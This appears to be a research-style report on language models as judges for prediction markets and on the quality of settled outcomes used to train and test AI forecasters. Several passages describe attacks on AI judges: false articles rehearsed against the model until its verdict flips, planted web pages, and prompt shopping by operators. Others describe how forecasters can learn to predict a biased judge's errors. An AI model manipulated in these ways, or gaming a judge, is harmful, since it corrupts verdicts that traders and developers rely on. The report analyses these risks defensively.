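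Voting helped far less than it would have if the models had made their mistakes independently, because they often failed on the same questions. With independent errors and an error rate of 18% each, the majority would have been right about 91% of the time, by the same calculation as for two of three sources agreeing. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. By the formula for related measurements, three models with an average correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.4 independent ones.

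The damage is clearest when all three agree on a wrong answer, because no voting rule can correct that. This happened on about 114 of the 1,189 questions, compared with about 7 expected if the errors had been independent.

Similar training data is one likely cause of the correlations, and it is also why Vass and colleagues doubt that a consensus of models can remove shared biases. But Kota also gave all three models the same evidence, so one missing article could mislead them all. The correlations therefore reflect both similar models and identical evidence. Having each model search separately would probably lower the correlations, though the searches may still lead to copies of the same article.

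Using copies of a single model is even weaker. The three Gemini agents of Bosse and colleagues would have kept all 1,499 questions, although the expert found that 3 of the 100 checked should have been thrown out. More copies of Gemini would have had the same tendency. Opus threw out all five questions that the system rejected, and it saw only the 131 on which the Gemini agents disagreed.

### What happened when the models debated

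Kota also had the models debate. Each gave an answer, read the other two models' reasoning and answered again. The majority answer was right 76.1% of the time, worse than any of the three models alone. Kota attributes this to confident mistakes spreading. Checking the work can expose a wrong step in an arithmetic problem, but when evidence is ambiguous, a well-argued wrong reading may look as convincing as the right one.

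This can happen, but it doesn't explain the drop in Kota's results. After reading one another's reasoning, the models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, for a net loss of two correct answers. Given the final scores, this means each model was only about 75% to 76% accurate before the debate. The most likely cause is the prompt, since Kota used separate prompts for the debate and the independent answers.

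The OpenAI model, whose errors were the least like the others', gave up more correct answers (26) than wrong ones (16). That fits the idea that a majority can lead an independent model to give up a correct answer, but chance could easily produce such a split.

In the debates, the models disagreed at first on 58 questions but agreed after reading one another's arguments. Those verdicts were right only 57% of the time, compared with 80% when the models had agreed from the start. A system that treated any agreement as a sign of reliability would have accepted about 25 wrong answers from this group, so it should measure agreement before the models see each other's work.

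### Why the models answered No

Kota gives an example of each of four other types of mistake. In each example, the right answer was Yes, and all three models answered No.

| Type of mistake | Question | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Would Glen Powell host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in season 51? | The ten sources listed hosts, but none mentioned Powell |
| Confusion about time | Would the S&P 500 share index rise above 6,699.99 between March 2025 and January 2026? | The sources were forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and the models took the lack of later data as a No |
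| Hallucination | Would "Star" appear on a Taylor Swift album? | The question was about the lyrics, but one model took "Star" to be a performer. The others reported that the word was missing |
| Shared bias | Would the first budget reconciliation bill to become law cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid? | The estimated cuts came to about $825 billion, but no source confirmed that a bill had become law |

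The Medicaid example is arguably another case of missing evidence. The criteria required the bill to become law, so it made sense for the models to look for proof that it had. But they could not decline to answer, because Kota's system accepted only Yes or No, with instructions to use best judgment if the evidence was ambiguous. Kota recommends adding an option to abstain, which would make some of these unanimous errors visible.

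Bosse and colleagues found the same weakness. One question was whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list in the last months of 2025. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they found no search results about such additions and took that as evidence that there were none, whereas a person would have checked the list itself.

According to Bosse and colleagues, most agents have trouble with databases that require filling in a form, pages that load their contents only after a click, and long PDFs. The choice of model also matters. Asked whether the US Department of Transportation would list certain grants on its website during a set period, Gemini relied on the page's "last updated" date. Opus, depending on its prompt, either found archived copies from the period or recognized that it could not verify the answer.

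These mistakes help explain why accuracy varies by subject. In Kota's test, the confidence-weighted vote was right on 93% of sports questions but only 66% of cryptocurrency questions and 58% of questions about companies. Many cryptocurrency questions depend on the price at a specific moment, which a program can get from an exchange much more reliably than a model can from news articles.

### Sending hard questions to people

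The models' agreement and stated confidence can show which verdicts to trust. Kota sorted the questions by whether the three models agreed and whether their average confidence was above or below the median, 0.91:

| Models' answers | Questions | Share of all questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree, high confidence | 563 | 47% | 97.9% |
| All agree, lower confidence | 415 | 35% | 75.4% |
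| Disagree | 211 | 18% | 57.8% |

If a platform accepted only the first group, then out of 10,000 similar questions it would issue about 4,700 automatic verdicts, about 100 of them wrong, and pass the other 5,300 questions to people. Bosse and colleagues' expert needed 13 minutes per question. At that rate, the 5,300 questions would take about 1,150 hours.

Accepting every unanimous verdict would leave people only about 1,800 questions, but about 960 of the 8,200 automatic verdicts would be wrong. The time needed to catch each error is a simple way to choose between the rules, assuming that the reviewers make no mistakes themselves:

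- For unanimous verdicts with lower confidence, people would spend about 53 minutes per error caught.
- For unanimous verdicts with high confidence, they would spend about ten hours per error caught.

A platform should have people review any contract with $100 million in trading, whatever the models answer. Ten hours of work is trivial for a contract of that size, though it may be too much for correcting one training label among thousands.

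The 97.9% figure is based on only 12 errors. If the questions were independent, the 95% interval for the error rate would be about 1.2% to 3.7%, or roughly 60 to 175 wrong verdicts among the 4,700. The true uncertainty is larger, because the 1,189 questions come from 703 separate markets. Kota also set the confidence cutoff using the same questions used to measure its accuracy. A different model might output high confidence far more often. Anyone adopting the rule should choose the cutoff on one set of resolved questions and test it on another.

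Reviewers never see confident, unanimous mistakes under this rule, so people should also check a random sample of the accepted verdicts. Checking 300 of them would take about 65 hours and show whether the error rate had risen well above 2%.

### Model judges compared with people

Models have some advantages. Kota puts the cost of UMA's bot at about half a cent per question, compared with 13 minutes of an expert's time. A model holds no tokens or bets, unlike many of the voters who decide UMA disputes. The better models in Wen and colleagues' test gave the same answer three times in a row on about 96% of questions. Developers can also test a model on thousands of resolved questions before anyone relies on it, and outsiders can repeat its work using saved prompts and evidence.

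Some of these advantages also help attackers. Someone who knows the model and the prompt can write a false article, run the judge on it in private and revise the article until the verdict changes. Nobody can rehearse like this with a human jury. The experiments with planted pages showed that one false page can be enough to mislead a search agent, and if several judges share the same evidence, they all see that page. Kota suggests that disagreement could still expose some attacks, since if a page fooled two models but not the third, the question would go to a person.

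A model that has no bets can still be run by someone who does. Whoever writes the prompt can influence the verdict, perhaps without meaning to. In Bosse and colleagues' test, two Gemini agents with the same prompt gave different answers on 70 questions, while an agent with a different prompt differed from each of them on 100 or more. An operator could try many reasonable-looking prompts and keep one that gave the answer it had bet on.

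The case for using models as judges is strong for routine questions with good records. For large or ambiguous questions, they are more useful for preparing the first answer and collecting the evidence. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here’s How* (2025) similarly recommends that AI propose answers and humans decide. UMA has an interest in this view because its business depends on human voters, but the error rates in these tests support it.

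### Fixing the model and prompt in advance

The obvious protection against a biased choice of prompt is to choose it before anyone knows the outcome. In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall proposes recording the exact model version and prompt on the blockchain when a contract opens. Traders could inspect both, along with the sources the model may use, before deciding whether to trade. The same model would then settle the contract. The venture capital firm a16z has a stake in this industry through its investment in Kalshi, which a16z crypto's *What happens when markets become computers?* mentions.

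A badly written question remains a problem even when the prompt is fixed. Hall's example is a contract on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, in which more than $6 million traded. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. The contract's rules could mean relying on official information, which favored Maduro, or on a consensus of credible reporting, which favored the opposition. Unless the prompt ranks these sources, the model has to choose between them, as did the voters who settled the contract.

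Hall accepts that models make mistakes but argues that a judge only needs to be predictable, because traders can allow for its known tendencies. That may be enough for a fair bet, but it isn't enough for establishing what happened, because a predictable judge can still be wrong.

The same model given the same prompt may reach different verdicts. The two identically prompted Gemini agents disagreed on nearly 5% of questions, probably because models generate text partly at random and because two searches can return different pages. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* argues that AI judges will help only if their decisions are reproducible. A platform could save the evidence first and then run the model with its randomness fixed, so that anyone could repeat the decision. This requires a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) are public, because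 outsiders can't be sure that a model run on a company's own computers hasn't changed.

A fixed model also becomes outdated. UMA's first bot reached only about 60% accuracy, and its successor reached 78% about a year later. A long-running contract tied to the first bot would have been left with the less accurate one. An old model may also wrongly reject reports of recent events, as chatbots did when the United States captured Maduro, and the company that hosts it may shut it down before the contract ends. A reasonable compromise is to fix a procedure for replacing the model. The contract could require whichever model scores best on a named public test 30 days before the deadline, with a named fallback if that model is unavailable. The prompt and the ranking of sources would stay the same.

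Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, a proposal from a company developing its own oracle, combines a fixed model with a token vote. The model gives the first answer, and voters can overturn it only with a large majority. Let ε be the model's error rate and α the share of votes needed to overturn its answer. An attacker needs a share α to overturn a correct answer, but only 1 − α to protect a wrong one. Gensyn measures the system's vulnerability as the larger of

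(1 − ε)(1 − α) and εα,

which is smallest when α = 1 − ε. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, voters would need a 95% majority to overturn it, and the vulnerability would be just under 5%. If people with bets could control the first answer, no threshold would reduce it below 50%.

The 95% threshold makes a correct answer very hard to overturn, but it also lets anyone with slightly more than 5% of the votes protect a wrong one. The wallet that cast about 25% of the votes on the Ukraine mineral deal could have done so easily. Gensyn acknowledges that people can learn the patterns in models' errors. A trader who knew that the model tends to answer No when news coverage is thin could look for obscure events that had happened, buy No shares and use a small block of votes to protect the error.

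Gensyn also suggests an appeals process that starts with a cheap model, lets anyone pay for a more expensive one, and ends with a token vote. This keeps costs low for questions that nobody contests. But if the more expensive model uses the same evidence, it may repeat the first one's mistake, so each appeal should begin with a new search.

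## Using settled facts to train and test AI systems

After a verdict settles a market or answers a question, developers can reuse it as a label. They can use thousands of these labels to train a model to forecast, and thousands more to test whether the training worked. Any mistakes by the judge, whether a language model, a company or a token vote, carry over into the labels.

### One round of outcome-based training

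Outcome-based training rewards a model for forecasts that match the verdict. Each round has five steps:

1. **Question.** The developer chooses a question with a deadline, and a date on which the model has to forecast.
2. **Forecast.** The model reads information from before that date and gives a probability. It usually makes several attempts, which can differ.
3. **Verdict.** A market, a program or another model settles the question. The label y is 1 for Yes and 0 for No.
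4. **Score.** Each forecast p earns a reward, often −(p − y)², the negative of its Brier score.
5. **Update.** A program adjusts the model to make the reasoning behind the better attempts more likely and the reasoning behind the worse ones less likely.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at one question. The average reward is −0.30 whichever way the question resolves.

| Forecast | Reward if the label is Yes | Difference from average | Reward if the label is No | Difference from average |
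|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.64 | −0.34 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| 40% | −0.36 | −0.06 | −0.16 | +0.14 |
| 60% | −0.16 | +0.14 | −0.36 | −0.06 |
| 80% | −0.04 | +0.26 | −0.64 | −0.34 |

A wrong label reverses all four signs, so the update encourages the reasoning it should discourage.

The update can also cause overconfidence even when every label is right. GRPO, a common training method, takes each reward's difference from the average for that question and divides it by the spread of those rewards. If every forecast is near 98% and the event happens, the differences are tiny, but the division enlarges them and pushes the model toward 100%. When such an event doesn't happen, the division shrinks what should be a large penalty. Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of forecasts fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale with this division and 7.9% without it. The model trained without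 it sometimes produced gibberish, so they added penalties for gibberish.

### Where developers get their labels

Prediction markets are the easiest source of settled facts. Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions, giving it news headlines from before a randomly chosen date. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because a second pass would have let it memorize the outcomes. The best version also trained on 100,000 automatically generated questions and combined seven forecasts for each test question. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.190 on 1,265 later questions, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for Polymarket's prices.

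Their precautions addressed leaked information but not wrong verdicts. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, excluded ambiguous resolutions from its Polymarket data. Doing so removes questions the platform couldn't settle, but it doesn't remove false verdicts that look clear, like the one on Ukraine's minerals.

News articles can supply far more labels. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) started with about 248,000 articles from five outlets. One language model wrote three questions per article and copied each answer from the text. Another rejected 60% of the questions, most often because the article didn't clearly support the answer. More than 40% of the questions selected at that stage contained their own answer, so a model rewrote or removed them. About 52,000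 of the original 745,000 questions remained.

To check these labels, Chandak and colleagues gave a third model each question with its source article, and it answered 95% correctly. The labels therefore usually match the articles, but the articles themselves could be wrong. An article may also report an event late, which can give a question the wrong date. For their test set, they added a web search, a search for the earliest date on which each answer was known, and a manual review, and only 302 of 1,000 questions passed.

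The answers were names and short phrases, so another model had to judge whether each one matched the label. The researchers found that its judgments were right at least 95% of the time. If 5% of the labels and a separate 5% of the judgments were wrong, nearly 10% of the rewards could be wrong.

The choice of reward also affected how often the model answered "Unknown". With a Brier-style reward alone, it did so about 40% of the time, because a correct answer given with 10% confidence earned only 0.19. Adding one point for every correct answer reduced the rate to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still does best by stating its real confidence. The trained model, with 8 billion parameters, had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

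*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to forecast events that had not happened yet. Each evening, the system collected 500 questions and recorded the models' forecasts. The next evening, it looked up the outcomes, using a separate program for each source, and updated the models. Three small models generally improved over eight days of training.

On average, the system discarded 35.65% of the questions because it could not retrieve an outcome. Some sources were late, and some events had been postponed or canceled. If a postponed event should count as a No, discarding it teaches the model that plans go ahead on time more often than they do. Han and colleagues also let the models read prediction markets, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to look up the odds.

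*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) used the current market price as the correct answer. A price of 70% is available immediately and is a less noisy target than the eventual Yes or No. But a model trained this way learns to reproduce the crowd's opinion, including its mistakes.

### A good score for outdated research

In most of these studies, the developers chose what the model read. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, instead used 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions to train a model to search for its own evidence. Filters blocked prediction-market sites and removed information from after the forecast date.

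The trained model scored 0.254 on 265 test questions, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, and Afifi and colleagues report that the trained model beat every frontier model they tested. Training improved the model's calibration, but it still scored slightly worse than a forecaster who always answered 50% would have (0.250). The market's prices scored 0.189.

One of their examples shows that a forecast can score well even when the research behind it is poor. The question, with a forecast date of 11 June 2026, was whether President Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June. The model searched for Trump's 2024 campaign policy, and its notes treated that year's election as undecided. It found nothing about the war or the negotiations of 2026. It forecast a 20% chance, the question resolved No, and the forecast received an excellent Brier score of 0.04.

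Over many questions, this kind of luck should average out. In the meantime, a developer can grade the research separately, as Chai and colleagues did. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that researchers report which of a model's actions receive credit.

### What random label errors do

Let η be the share of labels that are wrong, and suppose the errors strike at random. A model with true accuracy a then has a measured accuracy of

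a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η.

With 5% of labels wrong, a model that is truly 95% accurate scores 90.5%, and one that is 90% accurate scores 86%. The models stay in the same order, but the gap shrinks from 5 points to 4.5. If both models answer the same questions, detecting the smaller gap takes about 23% more questions.

Random errors also change the best forecast. Someone who believes an event has probability p should expect a Yes label with probability

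η + (1 − 2η)p.

Forecasting that number gives the best expected score under both the Brier rule and the logarithmic rule.

| True belief | Best forecast with 5% label errors |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 86% |
| 98% | 93.2% |
| 99.9% | 94.9% |

The damage is greatest for rare events. A model trained on such labels would learn to give a one-in-a-thousand event a chance of about one in twenty, so it would be useless for comparing small risks.

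Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, prove a related result for the logarithmic score. They assume that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and consider a forecaster who refuses to go below a limit t or above 1 − t. The best limit is

t = 2η / (1 + 2η),

or about 9% when η is 5%. A cautious forecaster who never goes outside the range from 9% to 91% would therefore beat one who always reports the true probability.

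These results are calculations and have not been tested by training a model. Observed error rates suggest that 5% is a cautious assumption. Paleka and colleagues cite 1% to 5% for questions resolved with the search service Perplexity. An expert checked the sample of 100 for Bosse and colleagues and found only two labels with Yes and No reversed. To test the effect on training directly, researchers could train one copy of a model with 5% of the labels reversed and another with the original labels, then compare the two.

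### Learning to predict the judge

Errors with a pattern are harder to fix because a model can learn the pattern. Suppose a judge wrongly answers Yes to a share α of the questions whose true answer is No, and wrongly answers No to a share β of those whose true answer is Yes. The best forecast becomes

α + (1 − α − β)p.

If a resolver relies on news coverage and misses 30% of events in places without reporters, a model that gives such an event a 98% probability will get its best expected score by forecasting 68.6%. Training on more labels from the same resolver would only reinforce the lower forecast.

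A token vote can create a stronger incentive. In a set of contracts, each event might have a 10% chance of having happened, but large voters have bet on Yes and have a 90% chance of winning the vote. A model that forecasts 10% has an expected Brier score of 0.73, while one that forecasts 90% has a score of 0.09 (lower is better). If the model can recognize these contracts, training will teach it to predict the vote.

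Models learn from patterns in a source. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on multiple-choice questions that other researchers had generated from news articles. The model was given no news and had no way to learn the outcomes, but it chose the right one of four answers up to 80% of the time. News articles mostly report things that happened, and the questions generated from them contained clues to the outcomes. Chandak and colleagues found that training on questions with leaked answers made their model worse at real forecasting.

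The formula predicts that a model trained on market verdicts will learn the interests of UMA's voters, but neither experiment shows this happening. A researcher could test the prediction by training a model on those verdicts and comparing its forecasts with independent rulings on disputed contracts.

Some systems already tell a model to look for the source that will decide the question. The instructions in *AlphaBet* (2026), a forecasting agent, tell it to identify the measurement source and warn that "a forecast of the wrong quantity scores zero however sound the reasoning". This is sensible advice for scoring well, but on the Paris temperature contract it means the agent would have to forecast the reading of a sensor that someone may have tampered with.

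### Testing on events that have already happened

The safest way to test a forecaster is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes. Developers often can't wait months, so they use backtests, in which a model is asked to forecast as if from an earlier date. A backtest is fair only if the model has no information from after that date, and Paleka and colleagues describe several ways it can get such information.

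The choice of test questions can reveal their answers. A test built in 2025 from questions that had already resolved might ask whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a Yes could not have resolved yet and the answer must be No. At least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset and 10% in another had similar problems. A test should include only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time the test was built.

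Search engines also reveal later information, even with a date limit. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Another search returned a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. Developers can filter out such pages, but this may also remove articles that originally pointed to the wrong answer, which makes the question easier. Chandak and colleagues used saved monthly copies of news sites instead of live search, with a cutoff one month before each question resolved.

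A model's stated training cutoff isn't reliable either. GPT-4o responded that it had no information about a November 2023 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi, but gave the date after researchers told it that its cutoff was later. The date might have been a guess, since newspapers had already discussed a possible visit.

A common check compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can't distinguish memorized answers from legitimate knowledge. They tested five leading models on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorized an outcome. Four still did significantly better on the older of these questions, probably because a model's knowledge of the world becomes more outdated as time passes after its cutoff.

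Zhang and Stadie propose two better checks:

- **Look for a jump at the cutoff.** Useful knowledge should fade gradually, but memorized outcomes stop abruptly.
- **Compare with a model that can't have seen any of the outcomes.** If both models do better on older questions by the same amount, leakage is not the cause.

These methods detected no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five models that had looked suspicious. But where leakage does occur, a little is enough to distort a score. If leaked information moves a forecast a share w of the way toward the outcome, the Brier score falls to (1 − w)² of what it would have been without the leak, so moving halfway removes 75% of the measured error.

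### Live benchmarks

A live benchmark uses questions about events that haven't happened yet, which prevents most leakage. Chai and colleagues finished training on 25 August 2026 and tested only on Polymarket questions that opened on or after 31 August. ForecastBench, one of the best-known benchmarks, regularly adds new questions from prediction markets and public datasets.

A model can copy other people's forecasts even when a question is still unresolved. ForecastBench has scored forecasts on unresolved questions against the human crowd's forecast, so a system could score perfectly by finding the market price. When Afifi and colleagues let models see prices, all the models scored between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the crowd's 0.189. A benchmark can hide the price to test a model's research, or show it and measure whether the model improves on it. A score is hard to interpret if nobody knows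 whether the model saw the price.

A benchmark's mix of questions also affects what its scores measure. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a count in which 3,220 of ForecastBench's 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflicts and followed two templates. One template asked whether a type of event would become more common in a country than its recent average. Success on these questions may be weak evidence of skill at forecasting an election or a court case.

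Many models also score too close together to rank. *Foresight Arena* (2026) is a live prediction-market benchmark that makes agents commit to their forecasts before revealing them. In a simulation based on published scores, models resembling the leading ones came within 0.005 Brier points of the market. The paper calculates that detecting a difference of 0.02 takes about 350 resolved questions, so 50 rounds of seven questions were too few to rank these models individually.

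### When a better score means a worse forecast

Paleka and colleagues give an example of how calibration can mislead. Suppose 100 cardinals are candidates for pope. One forecaster gives each of them a 1% chance and is perfectly calibrated, since one in 100 wins. Another gives 10% to five favorites, including the winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. This forecast is more useful but less well calibrated, because one in five of the favorites won when the forecast implied one in ten. It correctly gets the better (lower) Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

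The Brier score gives little credit for skill on rare events. Take 50 questions with a 50% chance of Yes and 50 with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others scores about 0.125. One who knows only the 5% chance for the rare events but lowers the score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10, and ranks higher because lower scores are better. A benchmark meant to test warnings of disasters should report rare events separately.

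A leaderboard can also reward gambling. Many questions about 2025 depended on who won the 2024 US presidential election. A forecaster who treated one candidate's victory as certain would have done very well or very badly on all of them, while one who gave honest probabilities would have scored in the middle. If enough models take part, the top one may have made a lucky bet. Testing from several starting dates reduces this risk because a single event affects fewer of the results.

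### Are market verdicts independent of any judge?

In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) used 100 Polymarket questions to compare ways of organizing several copies of a language model. One reason they give for using prediction markets is that an external oracle records the resolution, which is "independent of any judge, curator, or evaluator."

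The researchers did not decide the outcomes, and no language model graded the answers, so neither could favor one of the systems being tested. This is an advantage over tests in which one model grades another's essays.

But the claim is too broad. An oracle records a decision that someone or something has made. On Polymarket, that can be a vote by UMA's token holders, some of whom have bets on the question. It would be more accurate to say that market verdicts are independent of the researchers and the models they test.

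The distinction probably made little difference to this experiment, because few of its 100 questions are likely to have had a false verdict. It would matter a great deal in a study of wars, secret negotiations or other subjects where people dispute the facts.

### Why rare disputes still matter

Suppose four questions in a test of 1,000 (0.4%) led to a dispute, and one of the four verdicts was false. Correcting that verdict would change a model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and its Brier score by at most 0.001. A model that got every undisputed question right and every disputed one wrong would still have an accuracy of 99.6%.

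That is reassuring for someone who wants to know how well a model forecasts sports results, but it doesn't show whether a model can tell if a ceasefire has begun, because the average barely reflects performance on the four questions that resemble that task. Collecting 100 disputed questions at this rate would take 25,000 ordinary ones. Test builders should therefore look for disputed cases deliberately and report them separately.

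One wrong label can also determine which of two closely matched models scores higher. The model trained by Afifi and colleagues led Claude Opus 4.5 by only 0.002, and a single reversed label could erase that lead.

Disputes are probably more common in forecasting datasets than on the whole platform. Afifi and colleagues kept only questions with at least $5,000 in trading and a price between 10% and 90% on the forecast date. These filters remove thousands of routine contracts and keep the ones people disagree about. Disputes are an easy way to find verdicts worth checking, though a dispute doesn't prove that the verdict is wrong.

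### Training on generated text

Models get most of their knowledge from ordinary text rather than from labels. Language models have written or revised a growing share of the web, and researchers disagree about how much this text will harm future models.

In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new version on text from the one before. The text got steadily worse, and by the ninth generation a passage about medieval buildings had turned into a list of jackrabbits. They called this model collapse. Rare content disappears first because a model's output can omit it by chance. If a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents and a model generates 1,000 new ones at the same rate, the chance that none contains the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A later model trained only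 on documents that lack the fact can't recover it.

The main reply is that developers keep their old data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in each generation, the damage was much smaller. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) compares replacing the old data with adding to it. In its mathematical model, if each generation replaces the data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten generations. If each generation adds to the old data instead, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times its starting value.

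That reply doesn't show that generated text is harmless. Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, found that a model can stop improving as its training set grows, even if only 1% of that set is generated text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked a different question, whether errors grow without limit, so both results can be right.

The forecasting studies suggest that generated text can be useful when it is checked against outside facts. Chandak and colleagues trained a model on questions written by a language model, with answers taken from news articles. Their model did better with 10,000 fully filtered questions than with 30,000 filtered only to remove leaked answers. The generated questions in Turtel and colleagues' *Future-as-Label* also led to better forecasts on real questions.

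None of this research directly measures whether models describe events accurately. Collapse experiments mostly measure how well a model predicts or imitates its original data. A model could write well and still repeat a false report that thousands of pages had copied. Keeping old data preserves facts already recorded, but it can't supply an account of a council meeting that no reporter attended. The facts most at risk are probably those with only one or two genuine records, because they are rare in the training data and a few generated pages can outnumber those records.

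### A labeling protocol

The following steps would let a developer find wrong labels and correct them without losing track of earlier results:

1. **Store the whole case.** Keep the question, the dated versions of its criteria, a saved copy of the evidence, and the name of whoever or whatever decided. For a language model, include the exact version and prompt.
2. **Record confidence.** A label with 60% confidence should count for less in training than one with 99%. Test the confidence figures against cases that experts have checked.
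3. **Keep "too early" and "undecided" as labels.** Look again after a day, a week and a month before giving up on a missing outcome. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions should have had no answer, and report that the forecasting site Metaculus has historically annulled about 8%. A developer who forces these into Yes or No creates errors.
4. **Re-check a random sample and every disputed item.** The reviewers should not see the existing label. At 13 minutes each, 400 checks take about 87 hours and measure a 5% error rate to within about 2 points. Count false Yes and false No labels separately, by subject and source, because a lopsided count reveals a bias that training would reinforce.
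5. **Report scores with and without disputed items.** Also report how many questions were undecided. If the ranking of two models changes, the test has not settled which is better.
6. **Give every correction a version number.** Keep the old label, the new one and the reason for the change. Score earlier models again on the corrected set, and record which version each model trained on.

A record for the contract on Strategy's bitcoin sale might look like this:

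| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Did Strategy sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026? |
| Criteria | The original rules, with Polymarket's note of 1 June stored separately |
| Evidence | A saved copy of Strategy's SEC filing of 1 June, with its hash |
| Label, version 1 | No, from the UMA vote of 3 June. Disputed |
| Label, version 2 | Yes, from a reviewer with no bet on the contract. Confidence 99% |
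| Reason for the change | The filing dates the sale between 26 and 31 May |
| Use | Version 2 for training a model on when the sale took place, version 1 only for studying how the market ruled |
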